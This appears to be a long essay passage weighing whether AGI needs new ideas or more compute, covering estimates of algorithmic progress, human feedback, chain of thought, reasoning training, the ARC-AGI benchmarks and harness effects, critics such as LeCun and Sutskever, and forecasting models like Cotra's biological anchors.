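The 2023 figures extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. All the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and the largest network had 29 million parameters. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total of 3,360 would become 485 or about 36,000, even with the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed. Better tuning might also narrow the gap, because researchers have spent years learning to tune large transformers but not large LSTMs.

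Some evidence suggests that scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues thought. They counted mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold saving, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute. One estimates a saving of 7 times at 10²² FLOP, and the other 20 times at 10²⁰. The exact shares are doubtful, but a few ideas probably mattered far more than the rest, and probably needed scale to do so.

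### The dispute over the yearly rate

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures more recent progress by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. It uses many benchmarks because every new model gets nearly full marks on a test that challenged GPT-3, so that test can't measure how capable GPT-5 is. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the combined scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

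Estimating compute's contribution required knowing how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same. Only three model families had suitable data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. On average, capability rose by k = 0.168 units times the natural logarithm of the factor by which compute increased. Attributing the remaining progress to algorithms implied that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year, with estimates ranging from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50.

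The range is so wide because the estimate is sensitive to k. With a k of 0.168, fivefold annual growth in compute contributes 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year. That leaves 0.28 for algorithms, equivalent to about 5.3 times as much compute, which is close to their figure. But the newest Llama family has a k of only 0.12. With that value, compute contributes 0.19 units and algorithms 0.36, equivalent to almost 20 times as much compute. With a lower k, more of the progress is left for algorithms, and each unit of it is equivalent to more compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why k was lower for that family.

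Later the same month, MIRI's technical governance team published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The analysis covers models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median line shows the required compute falling 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

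Trend lines of this kind are often fitted to only a few models. Anson Ho mentions that GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from these two models would give a fivefold efficiency gain every month, or a gain of about 244 million times (5¹²) a year.

"Catch-up" progress also differs from progress at the frontier. It measures the fall in compute needed to reach a level of capability that another developer has already reached. Followers can use methods that leaders can't, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities for 3% of the training compute, but it needed BERT to learn from, and the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the sixfold estimate, agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up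 progress. Progress at the frontier could still be much slower.

The newest measurement, from *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), is also the lowest. Patel and Han combined seven public model recipes with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They trained the combinations from scratch with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these factors gives 44, but the measured joint gain was only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. As in the ablations, multiplying separate gains overstates the total.

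The table sets these estimates beside each other. The last column assumes that compute grows fivefold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 78% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction for 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 68% |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss of language models, 2012–2023 | About 3 times | 59% |
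| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores | 6 times | 47% |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 37% |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60 times | 28% |

The rates differ by a factor of almost 40, but compute's share only ranges from about a quarter to about three quarters, because logarithms compress large numbers. The two catch-up figures are the least informative about why frontier systems improved, since they combine the leaders' growing budgets with the followers' savings. Without them, compute's share ranges from just under half to a little over three quarters.

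Ho's best guess is that algorithms become about 10 times more efficient each year, which would attribute 41% of progress to compute, but he thinks the figure could be anywhere from 2 to 50. He also doubts that ideas alone could produce such a rate. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's training recipe would be about a million times more efficient than that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two networks are not very different in design.

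### Better data as progress in "algorithms"

Researchers usually calculate "algorithmic progress" by subtracting the effect of compute from total progress, so the term covers everything else that changed. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that this remainder is mostly better data. AI developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and pay billions of dollars for more.

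Patel and Han's experiment supports him at small scale. The result may not carry over to frontier models, because a small network has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb a lot of low-quality text. Strict filtering also leaves less text to train on. Forethought cites a paper which found that with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

If much of the progress credited to algorithms came from data, the studies give less support to the view that progress depends on insight. A company that trains a classifier to pick useful web pages has done good engineering but learned very little about the nature of intelligence.

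Patel and Han warn against dismissing the work on models, though. They think its main value was that it made large training runs possible. As networks grow, gradients explode, chips run out of memory, and training becomes too slow. A change that prevents these problems may save nothing on a small network that would have trained well anyway.

### What a saving in compute leaves out

Every study here counts an idea only if it reduces the compute needed for a known task. Calling a new method ten times more efficient requires knowing how much compute the old method would have needed to match its performance. Some methods level off before they reach that performance, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the efficiency gain is then undefined, or informally infinite. The early Go program RLGO was probably such a method, so no yearly rate could express how much AlphaGo's ideas contributed.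 The studies also miss the benefit of training a model to follow instructions, which made it much more useful without reducing the compute needed for pretraining.

The measurements are therefore a poor test of Ines's view that AGI needs a new way of learning. If someone had found one, it might barely show up in these figures. The figures also cover only tasks that existing models can do, so they can't show whether it is still missing.

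These measurements are more informative about ideas that replace a large but finite amount of compute, which count as conceptual insights only if that compute was not feasible. By this test, the transformer probably qualifies. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 3,360-fold saving is worth about five years of growth, so LSTMs with the same budgets might have reached the level of 2023's transformers around 2028. But investors funded those budgets because the results kept impressing them, and they are unlikely to have waited five extra years for LSTMs to become useful. Engineers found the transformer while working on translation, without any general theory of intelligence.

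The other limit is that the share of progress credited to ideas depends on whether we add the ideas or the compute first. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the ideas they considered together reduce the compute needed by a factor of 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If we go from an old network at the lower budget to a modern one at the higher budget by adding the compute first, the ideas contribute a factor of 3,360, which is 37% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. If we add the ideas first, they contribute a factor of 20, or 13%, and compute accounts for the rest. Both orders have the same start and end points, and neither is more correct.

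The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders of adding the factors. In this case it would give ideas a 25% share. "Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision", an earlier paper that shares two authors with the 2024 language-model study, used this method and attributed 25 to 70% of the gains in image recognition to algorithms. Averaging is a fair way to divide credit, but it is a convention, and it doesn't tell us what would have happened without the ideas or without the compute.

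The yearly rate has the same problem. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer design every year with more and more compute. Its algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. A steady rate of "algorithmic progress" can therefore appear even if nobody has had a new idea for years.

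Forethought adds that compute also affects which ideas people find. At today's scale, a good transformer might be a thousand times better than an LSTM, and a badly built one might still be a hundred times better, so researchers with today's budgets could hardly have missed the idea. In a small experiment, a badly built transformer might have lost to a well-tuned rival. If most important ideas are like this, large budgets should help researchers find any that AGI still requires, so the need for more insights is weaker evidence that AGI is far off than it might seem.

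## Frontier systems since 2020 and the ideas they needed

Efficiency figures may not reflect an idea that gives a network an ability it would never have gained from scale alone. To look for such ideas, we can ask whether a much larger GPT-3 would have made each of AI companies' later changes unnecessary. The main changes were human feedback, written-out reasoning, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and tools.

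### From GPT-3 to agents

GPT-3 continued whatever text it received. A user who typed a question might get an answer, or might get five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. In 2022 OpenAI addressed this with InstructGPT. People wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of its own answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences by minimising

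−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r is the score of an answer to request x, people preferred y₁ to y₂, and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to give high-scoring answers, while a penalty kept it close to its original behaviour.

OpenAI's evaluators preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A larger GPT-3 would have predicted what users wanted more accurately, especially from a careful prompt, but it would still have been trained to produce the most likely continuation. Even a perfect predictor of internet text would follow a question with more questions whenever a real page would. Human feedback therefore supplied an objective that scale did not, although the knowledge in the answers came mostly from the earlier training.

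The method came from alignment researchers. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others wanted a way to give a machine goals that nobody can write down as a formula. They had people compare pairs of short clips of a simulated robot, which learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgments. They developed the method by experiment, without a general theory of agents.

Chain-of-thought prompting was a much smaller change. In 2022 researchers at Google put eight worked examples, with intermediate steps written out, before each school arithmetic problem. This raised the score of their largest language model, PaLM, from 17.9% to 56.9% without further training. Much smaller models gained nothing or got worse, so the idea would have looked useless a few years earlier.

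A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can do before producing a token. Writing down an intermediate result and reading it back gives it another pass through all its layers. People were already prompting models to do this when William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, that a transformer that answers at once cannot solve certain simple step-by-step problems once they are long enough, while one that writes out enough steps can. Making the network wider doesn't remove this limit. This is perhaps the clearest case of a capability that scaling up the existing method would not have provided, yet it took only a few lines of prompt.

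OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024, learned to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning. OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a method of this kind in January 2025. For each problem, the network writes a group of solutions and a program checks the final answers. Solution i gets a reward rᵢ, and its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

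Training makes a solution's tokens more likely if the solution's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. Each right solution then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the network learns nothing. The method therefore needs a network that already succeeds occasionally, which earlier scaling had produced.

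DeepSeek reported that its model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% in this way, with no change in the size of the network. OpenAI soon provided a rough test of scaling up instead. By Karpathy's account, it used about ten times as much compute to train GPT-4.5 as GPT-4, without any such training in reasoning. Scale clearly helped on AIME, but the new kind of training helped more. OpenAI reported scores of 9.3% for GPT-4o, 36.7% for GPT-4.5 and 87.3% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

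Some of that gain may have come from drawing out abilities the networks already had. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that, given hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original networks solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. The finding may not hold for later systems, which had much more reinforcement learning. Also, a network that is right once in 300 attempts is of little use unless someone can identify the correct one.

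The last change gave models tools. An agent is a language model run in a loop. It reads the state of a task, writes a command or a short program, gets the result and continues. Programmers built such loops around GPT-4 in 2023, but the agents mostly repeated themselves without making progress. The loop is simple, and better models made it useful. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* describes a Google experiment in which four agents had to kill the game's final dragon in a randomly generated world. They controlled their characters through a standard programming library and had no assigned roles or strategy. Google reports that they finished in about 27 hours, after writing 2,783 programs and dying 605 times, at a cost of $810. According to Engadget, such feats used to require custom AI software.

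| Change | What it added | Would a larger GPT-3 have had it? | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Answers that people want | Only in part, through careful prompts | Experiments by alignment researchers |
| Chain of thought | More steps of computation per answer | No, for long enough problems | Trial, with theory later |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | Reliable long reasoning | In part, at much greater cost | An old method, applied by trial |
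| Tools | The ability to act and see the result | No, but the loop is easy to write | Trial |

All four keep the transformer and gradient descent, so none is a new paradigm like deep learning. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is probably about as large an idea as the transformer, and chain of thought was a trick that turned out to matter a lot. Developments so far support someone who said in 2018 that AGI needed a few more ideas of the transformer's size, but not someone who expected those ideas to come from a theory of intelligence.

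### A test built to resist scale

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, because a system can score highly on a familiar task through practice alone. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and counting. Every puzzle is different and has few examples, so memorizing answers or learning statistical patterns from a large training set shouldn't help much.

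For five years the test did what Chollet intended. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, 913 teams entered the first contest in 2020, and the winner scored about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring zero and GPT-4o, four years later, about 5%. The foundation still finds that models do poorly on the 2019 puzzles when they answer without reasoning first.

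In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles, but not on those in the test. Chollet called the result a breakthrough and took it as support for his view, because giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced it. Supporters of scaling could reply that o3 was still a large transformer with no built-in concept of an object.

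ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format and harder rules. People took about 300 seconds on a typical puzzle, compared with 30 on the first version. The best entry in that year's contest, from a team at Nvidia, scored 24% with a network of only 4 billion parameters. The team trained it on artificial puzzles and then again on each test puzzle. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

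Scores like that may partly reflect practice. The foundation points out that a company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. Any new puzzle is then similar to one the model has seen. The foundation believes this has happened, intentionally or not, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to the colours that ARC assigns to numbers, although it had received only grids of bare numbers and no mention of ARC. If this is how models beat the first two versions, scale worked by leaving little that was new to them, rather than by teaching them to handle novelty.

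### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores of September 2026

The third version, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions or goal and has to work out both by acting. In January, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous contest, had listed exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment as new capabilities that AI would need to succeed at the games.

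The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a good human player needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Reasoning between actions does not lower the score. Later levels count for more, and the total for a game cannot exceed 100%.

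At first, language models did worse than a simple search on ARC-AGI-3. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program with no prior training that mapped the states it had reached and tried the most promising untested actions first. On a preview of six games, it solved a median of 30 of 52 levels, far more than the agents built on leading language models.

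| Date (2026) | System | Score on version 3 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Official test at launch |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard harness |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard harness |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Harness not given in the report |

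The first figure comes from the April revision of the foundation's paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the original figures from March, when the best model scored 0.37%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called that score scandalously bad for something people find easy and scandalously good next to the previous model's 0.43%. He noted that a line through the scores would reach the top by the end of the year, and the scores got there sooner than that.

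A harness is the software that passes information between a model and its task. In the Standard harness, the model chooses what to write in its notes, and only those notes carry over to the next turn. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises the conversation when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued for such features in July. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to The Decoder, the model lost its reasoning after each action in the official test.

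ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results at six levels of reasoning effort. With OpenAI's Provider Adapter, scores range from 96.7% with no reasoning to 99.9% with a lot. With the Standard harness, they range from 17.5% to 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. A model set not to reason presumably has little hidden reasoning to keep. If so, most of the difference came from remembering the game so far.

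People who think scale is enough can say that the last 37 points came from ordinary software. The Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of these games, whereas researchers at Duke University wrote their harness after seeing a few of them. That harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0 on another. Believers in scale alone can add that a person who forgot every thought after each move would do badly too. Scores rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in under six months, with no theory of exploration or goals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

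Those who think ideas were needed can point to the same table of results. A larger GPT-3 with no other changes would still score near zero, since models that don't reason before answering fail even Chollet's older puzzles. Astra's results came from reinforcement learning, reasoning and a way of managing memory that engineers added outside the model. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, where the model itself has to select what to write down. With that harness, Astra still fell well short of a full score.

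Both descriptions are accurate, but they use "scaling" to mean different things. Chollet was right that scaling would fail his test if the word means the 2020 recipe, but if it means whatever the companies are using now, scaling passed all three versions, each faster than the last. A prediction made in 2019 has to mean something close to the first sense, but the second matters more for estimating how long AGI will take.

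Some of Chollet's stronger predictions failed. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* describes an interview in which Chollet called language models a dead end for AGI and said that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years. ARC Prize also admits that it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

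It was much less cost-efficient than people. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 to $18. The price of using models has been falling quickly, so the gap may not last.

A more serious doubt is whether Astra was trained on similar games. The Decoder raised this doubt about Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of the games was public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way it did worse. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't show what Anthropic used. The obvious way to check Astra too would be to test it on an independent set of unfamiliar games.

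Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at the launch that people may one day say AGI arrived "about this time", perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but declined to call it AGI because the test's games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and definite endings. By the time Astra's successor appeared, the test could distinguish little. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that ARC Prize confirmed the successor's score of 100% in November, but that the new model did no better than the old one on an index of coding agents. It scored 62 on a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

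### Three arguments that something is still missing

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks the brain's cortex begins life knowing very little and learns nearly everything by one general method. People with such brains invented writing, mathematics and industry without first having a large body of existing text to learn from, as language models do. Byrnes concludes that the brain uses a more powerful learning algorithm that researchers have not found, and that it must be fairly compact because the genome has little room to describe it. He expects it to need surprisingly little hardware, so AGI could arrive abruptly and from a direction that current trends don't reveal.

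The brain proves that a better algorithm exists, but a worse one might still reach AGI. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with a method far inferior to AlphaZero's. Astra also counts somewhat against Byrnes's view, because it worked out the rules of games that came with no explanation. He can answer that the games are tiny, and that holding their rules in a context window for a few hours is different from building up expertise over years. A system of the current kind would refute him if it worked for a long time in a field with no human-written texts or automatic checker, and built up knowledge that its later work depended on.

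Yann LeCun thinks language models fall short because they learn from text and predict it word by word. He estimates that a four-year-old has learned how objects behave from about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual input, roughly the amount of text used to train the largest language models. He wants networks that predict abstract descriptions of what will happen in the world and use those predictions to plan. In September 2026 he was still telling the French magazine Alliancy that language models were not a viable path to human-level intelligence.

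LeCun has also argued that errors build up. If each token has an independent chance e of taking an answer off course, the chance that n tokens stay on course is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001 and n = 10,000, the chance of a correct answer is about 1 in 22,000. The mathematics is right, but the assumption that mistakes can't be corrected has not held up. Reasoning models write very long chains and often reach the correct answer because they notice mistakes and go back to fix them. The Minecraft agents also recovered from failures, and won despite dying 605 times.

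LeCun's point about the physical world is stronger. ARC Prize found that Astra, which uses a network trained largely on text, turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models of how their parts interact. Those are world models of a kind, but a game on a grid with 16 colours and exact rules is much simpler than a real kitchen. If a system built around a language model could control a robot in strange houses and learn new chores with about as much practice as a teenager needs, LeCun would be wrong.

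Ilya Sutskever's doubts are harder to dismiss as an outsider's, since he worked on AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called the years up to 2020 an age of research and the years since an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research with much bigger computers. He thinks models generalise far worse than people. In one of his examples, a model fixes a bug but introduces a second, then brings back the first when it fixes the second. He also compared current models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and may have a worse career than one who did well after 100.

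He expects scaling to keep bringing improvements while something important stays missing. No benchmark score can easily prove him wrong, which makes his claim safer but less informative. The reply is that enough practice on enough kinds of task may cover most of what people want done, and then the missing quality would matter little in the economy, whatever it meant for science. TecStudio relays user complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra repeats steps in cycles during long tasks, which gives his view some anecdotal support. A model would refute his view if it joined an unfamiliar workplace and became good at the job within weeks, from ordinary experience, without its developers having trained it on imitations of that job.

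Sutskever and LeCun both lead companies whose appeal to investors depends on new research being needed, while OpenAI has the opposite interest. These interests are a reason to prefer the stated tests over anyone's confidence, though they don't make the arguments wrong. Sutskever, LeCun and Byrnes all hold versions of the capability claim, and are closest to Ines, who expects AGI to need a new way of learning. Byrnes and LeCun think it needs something close to a new paradigm, while Sutskever doesn't say how big the missing idea is.

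### Whether models now find the ideas

If AGI still needs new ideas, AI systems might find some of them. The most striking evidence came in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. OpenAI selected and counted the manuscripts itself, and mathematicians will need time to judge how many of the results matter.

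Anthropic measures something closer to AI research itself. In September 2026 it said that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, under human supervision. Anthropic defined the measure and used its own models to rate the work, so the rise is more believable than the level. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of a smaller model's training by itself. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, though this rating is also a self-assessment.

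Independent evidence is thinner and less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and both models are now several months old. Still, the agents failed at the part of the research that requires judging what a result is worth, and company statistics on how much work a model leads could easily miss this failure.

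This contrast fits the foundation's rule in *ARC-AGI-3* that current systems can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check answers. Mathematics with Lean meets both conditions. Much of AI engineering does too, since a small experiment can often show whether a change to the training recipe lowers the loss. Models should therefore be good at finding tuning tricks, and perhaps a better architecture, if someone pays for large enough tests.

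A new paradigm is much harder to check. Researchers had the main ingredients of AlexNet for decades before they had the data and hardware to show that they worked, and until then neural networks looked mediocre on most tests. An automated researcher that kept whatever scored best would have dropped them. If Ines is right about what is missing, current systems are weakest at finding it, though they could still help people find it sooner by making the experiments cheaper.

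## Forecasting models, surveys and bets

How one should forecast AGI depends on whether one thinks it is limited by new ideas or by compute. The Median Group, a small research organisation, built a model based on how fast people find new ideas. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built one based on how fast compute grows. The two models' median dates for AGI are more than nine centuries apart.

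### Counting insights

The Median Group based its forecasting model on the assumption that AI progresses as people accumulate insights, by which it meant advances in understanding that let a machine do more with the same resources. Epoch AI described the model's steps in a review of forecasts from around the end of 2022. The modellers listed past discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, so a discovery had to be roughly as significant as a new architecture to count. They counted how many such discoveries people had made by each year since 1945 and fitted a straight line to the counts. The user then guesses what share of the insights needed for AGI is already on the list, and the model extends the line until it reaches the total implied by that guess.

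Suppose the list had 30 insights in 2020, or one for every two and a half years since 1945. If those are three quarters of what AGI needs, ten are missing and the last one arrives in 2045. If they are half, thirty are missing and the last one arrives in 2095. The number 30 turns out not to matter. If the line starts from zero in 1945 and f is the share found by 2020, the wait in years is

75 × (1/f − 1)

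| Share of insights found by 2020 | Wait from 2020 | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 years | 2028 |
| 75% | 25 years | 2045 |
| 50% | 75 years | 2095 |
| 25% | 225 years | 2245 |
| 10% | 675 years | 2695 |

Nobody knows f, so the model also lets users spread their guesses over a Pareto distribution, which leaves some probability for very large totals. In a simple version of this, the chance of AGI by year Y is

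P = 1 − (75/(Y − 1945))^a

where a smaller a gives more weight to a long list of missing insights. Setting a to one quarter gives 8% by 2050, 17% by 2100 and a median in the 3100s. The figures that Epoch AI gives for the Median Group's model are 8%, 15% and a median after 3000, so its assumptions must have been similar in effect. But a value of one quarter amounts to even odds that by 2020 people had found less than a sixteenth of the insights they needed. The late date comes almost entirely from that guess, and a list of past discoveries can't tell anyone whether it is right.

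The assumption of a straight line is also doubtful. Epoch AI points out that the easiest insights may have come first, which would make the model too optimistic, or that growing investment may speed up discovery, which would make it too pessimistic. The model also counts every insight equally, whereas Gundlach and colleagues credited the transformer alone with most of the efficiency gain they could explain. Compute appears in the model only as something that might help people have ideas. Under the model, for AGI to arrive by 2030, people would need to have found 88% of the insights by 2020, however much companies have spent on chips since then. Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted the assumptions, and gave this one a weight of 3%.

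### Biological anchors

Cotra's model got 50%. She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model asks how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when somebody will be able and willing to pay for that much. No one had trained one, so she took her estimates from nature:

- the computation a human brain does while a person grows up
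- the compute needed to train a network of about the brain's size, on tasks that take seconds, weeks or years
- the same kind of estimate for a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has room for
- the computation in all the nervous systems that ever lived, up to the evolution of humans.

These anchors range from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² FLOP. Cotra took a weighted average of them and assigned a 10% probability to all of them being too low. To estimate the supply of effective compute, she forecast the price of compute, how much companies would spend on a training run, and algorithmic efficiency.

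By one account, Cotra thought that 10³⁵ FLOP had about an even chance of being enough. GPT-3 had taken a little over 10²³, which leaves a gap of roughly twelve factors of ten. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, closing that gap takes 12/log₁₀ g years. With g = 3.6, about the rate that her assumptions implied, this rough calculation gives 22 years, or 2042. Her own date was later because she expected growth in spending to slow. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives her original result as about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

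Cotra's model considers two kinds of insight: steady, incremental improvements in algorithms, and breakthroughs that cut the compute required from an impossible amount to a feasible one. It is still a model of the scale side because it doesn't need a breakthrough. Incremental improvements are enough for AI to arrive once the money and chips are available.

### Whether a brain can tell you how much compute AGI needs

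Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objected that the compute AGI needs depends on the method, which nobody yet knew. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have forecast AGI by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use power differently from brains, and he expected them to use compute differently too.

One of his examples was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in the 1980s had estimated the brain's computing power and extrapolated the price of hardware. According to Yudkowsky, computers reached Moravec's threshold around 2008 and no AGI followed. Several readers thought this was unfair. In his 1988 book, Moravec expected desktop computers to have human-equivalent power in 40 years, or 2028, and machines to surpass people in every important way within 50, or by 2038. Neither date looks unreasonable now. Yudkowsky may have been premature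 in calling biological forecasting "the trick that never works" in his subtitle.

Yudkowsky's objection to the method itself is harder to dismiss. In the comments under his essay, the researcher Carl Shulman defended Cotra's emphasis on compute, arguing that it was the best single input to track because it had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked whether any amount of compute would let ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3. If not, the amount of compute needed with today's methods may be enormous, or no amount may be enough.

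Paul Christiano offered chess data that supports both of them. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of well over 1,000, so hardware seems to have mattered far more. But if the target is the standard of play in 2015, software seems to matter far more, because the 1995 program can't reach that standard with any reasonable amount of hardware. Which one seems to matter more depends on which end of the period one measures from, just as the results of the language-model studies depend on the order in which ideas and compute are added.

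Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation had commissioned Cotra's work, conceded much of this. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* he called biological anchors the best available method for a best guess, while admitting that it lacked the decades of expert work behind climate models. In the title of his follow-up for sceptics, he described the method as being about "bounding, not pinpointing" the date. On this view, if a crude method can produce AGI at a certain cost, a better one can only lower that cost. Unknown methods would therefore bring AGI forward, and the anchors would still be evidence that it will probably be affordable this century.

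This is a good reply to Yudkowsky, who also expected AGI sooner than Cotra did. It doesn't work against someone like Ines, who expects AGI to need a new way of learning. She can say that a brain-sized network trained with 2020 methods would never become an AGI, so the computation needed to train one puts no bound on what AGI would require. She should find the evolution anchor hardest to reject, because natural selection did produce brains without understanding them. But rerunning evolution would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in, and over 90% of the computation in Cotra's estimate comes from nematodes, whose relevance to human intelligence is not obvious.

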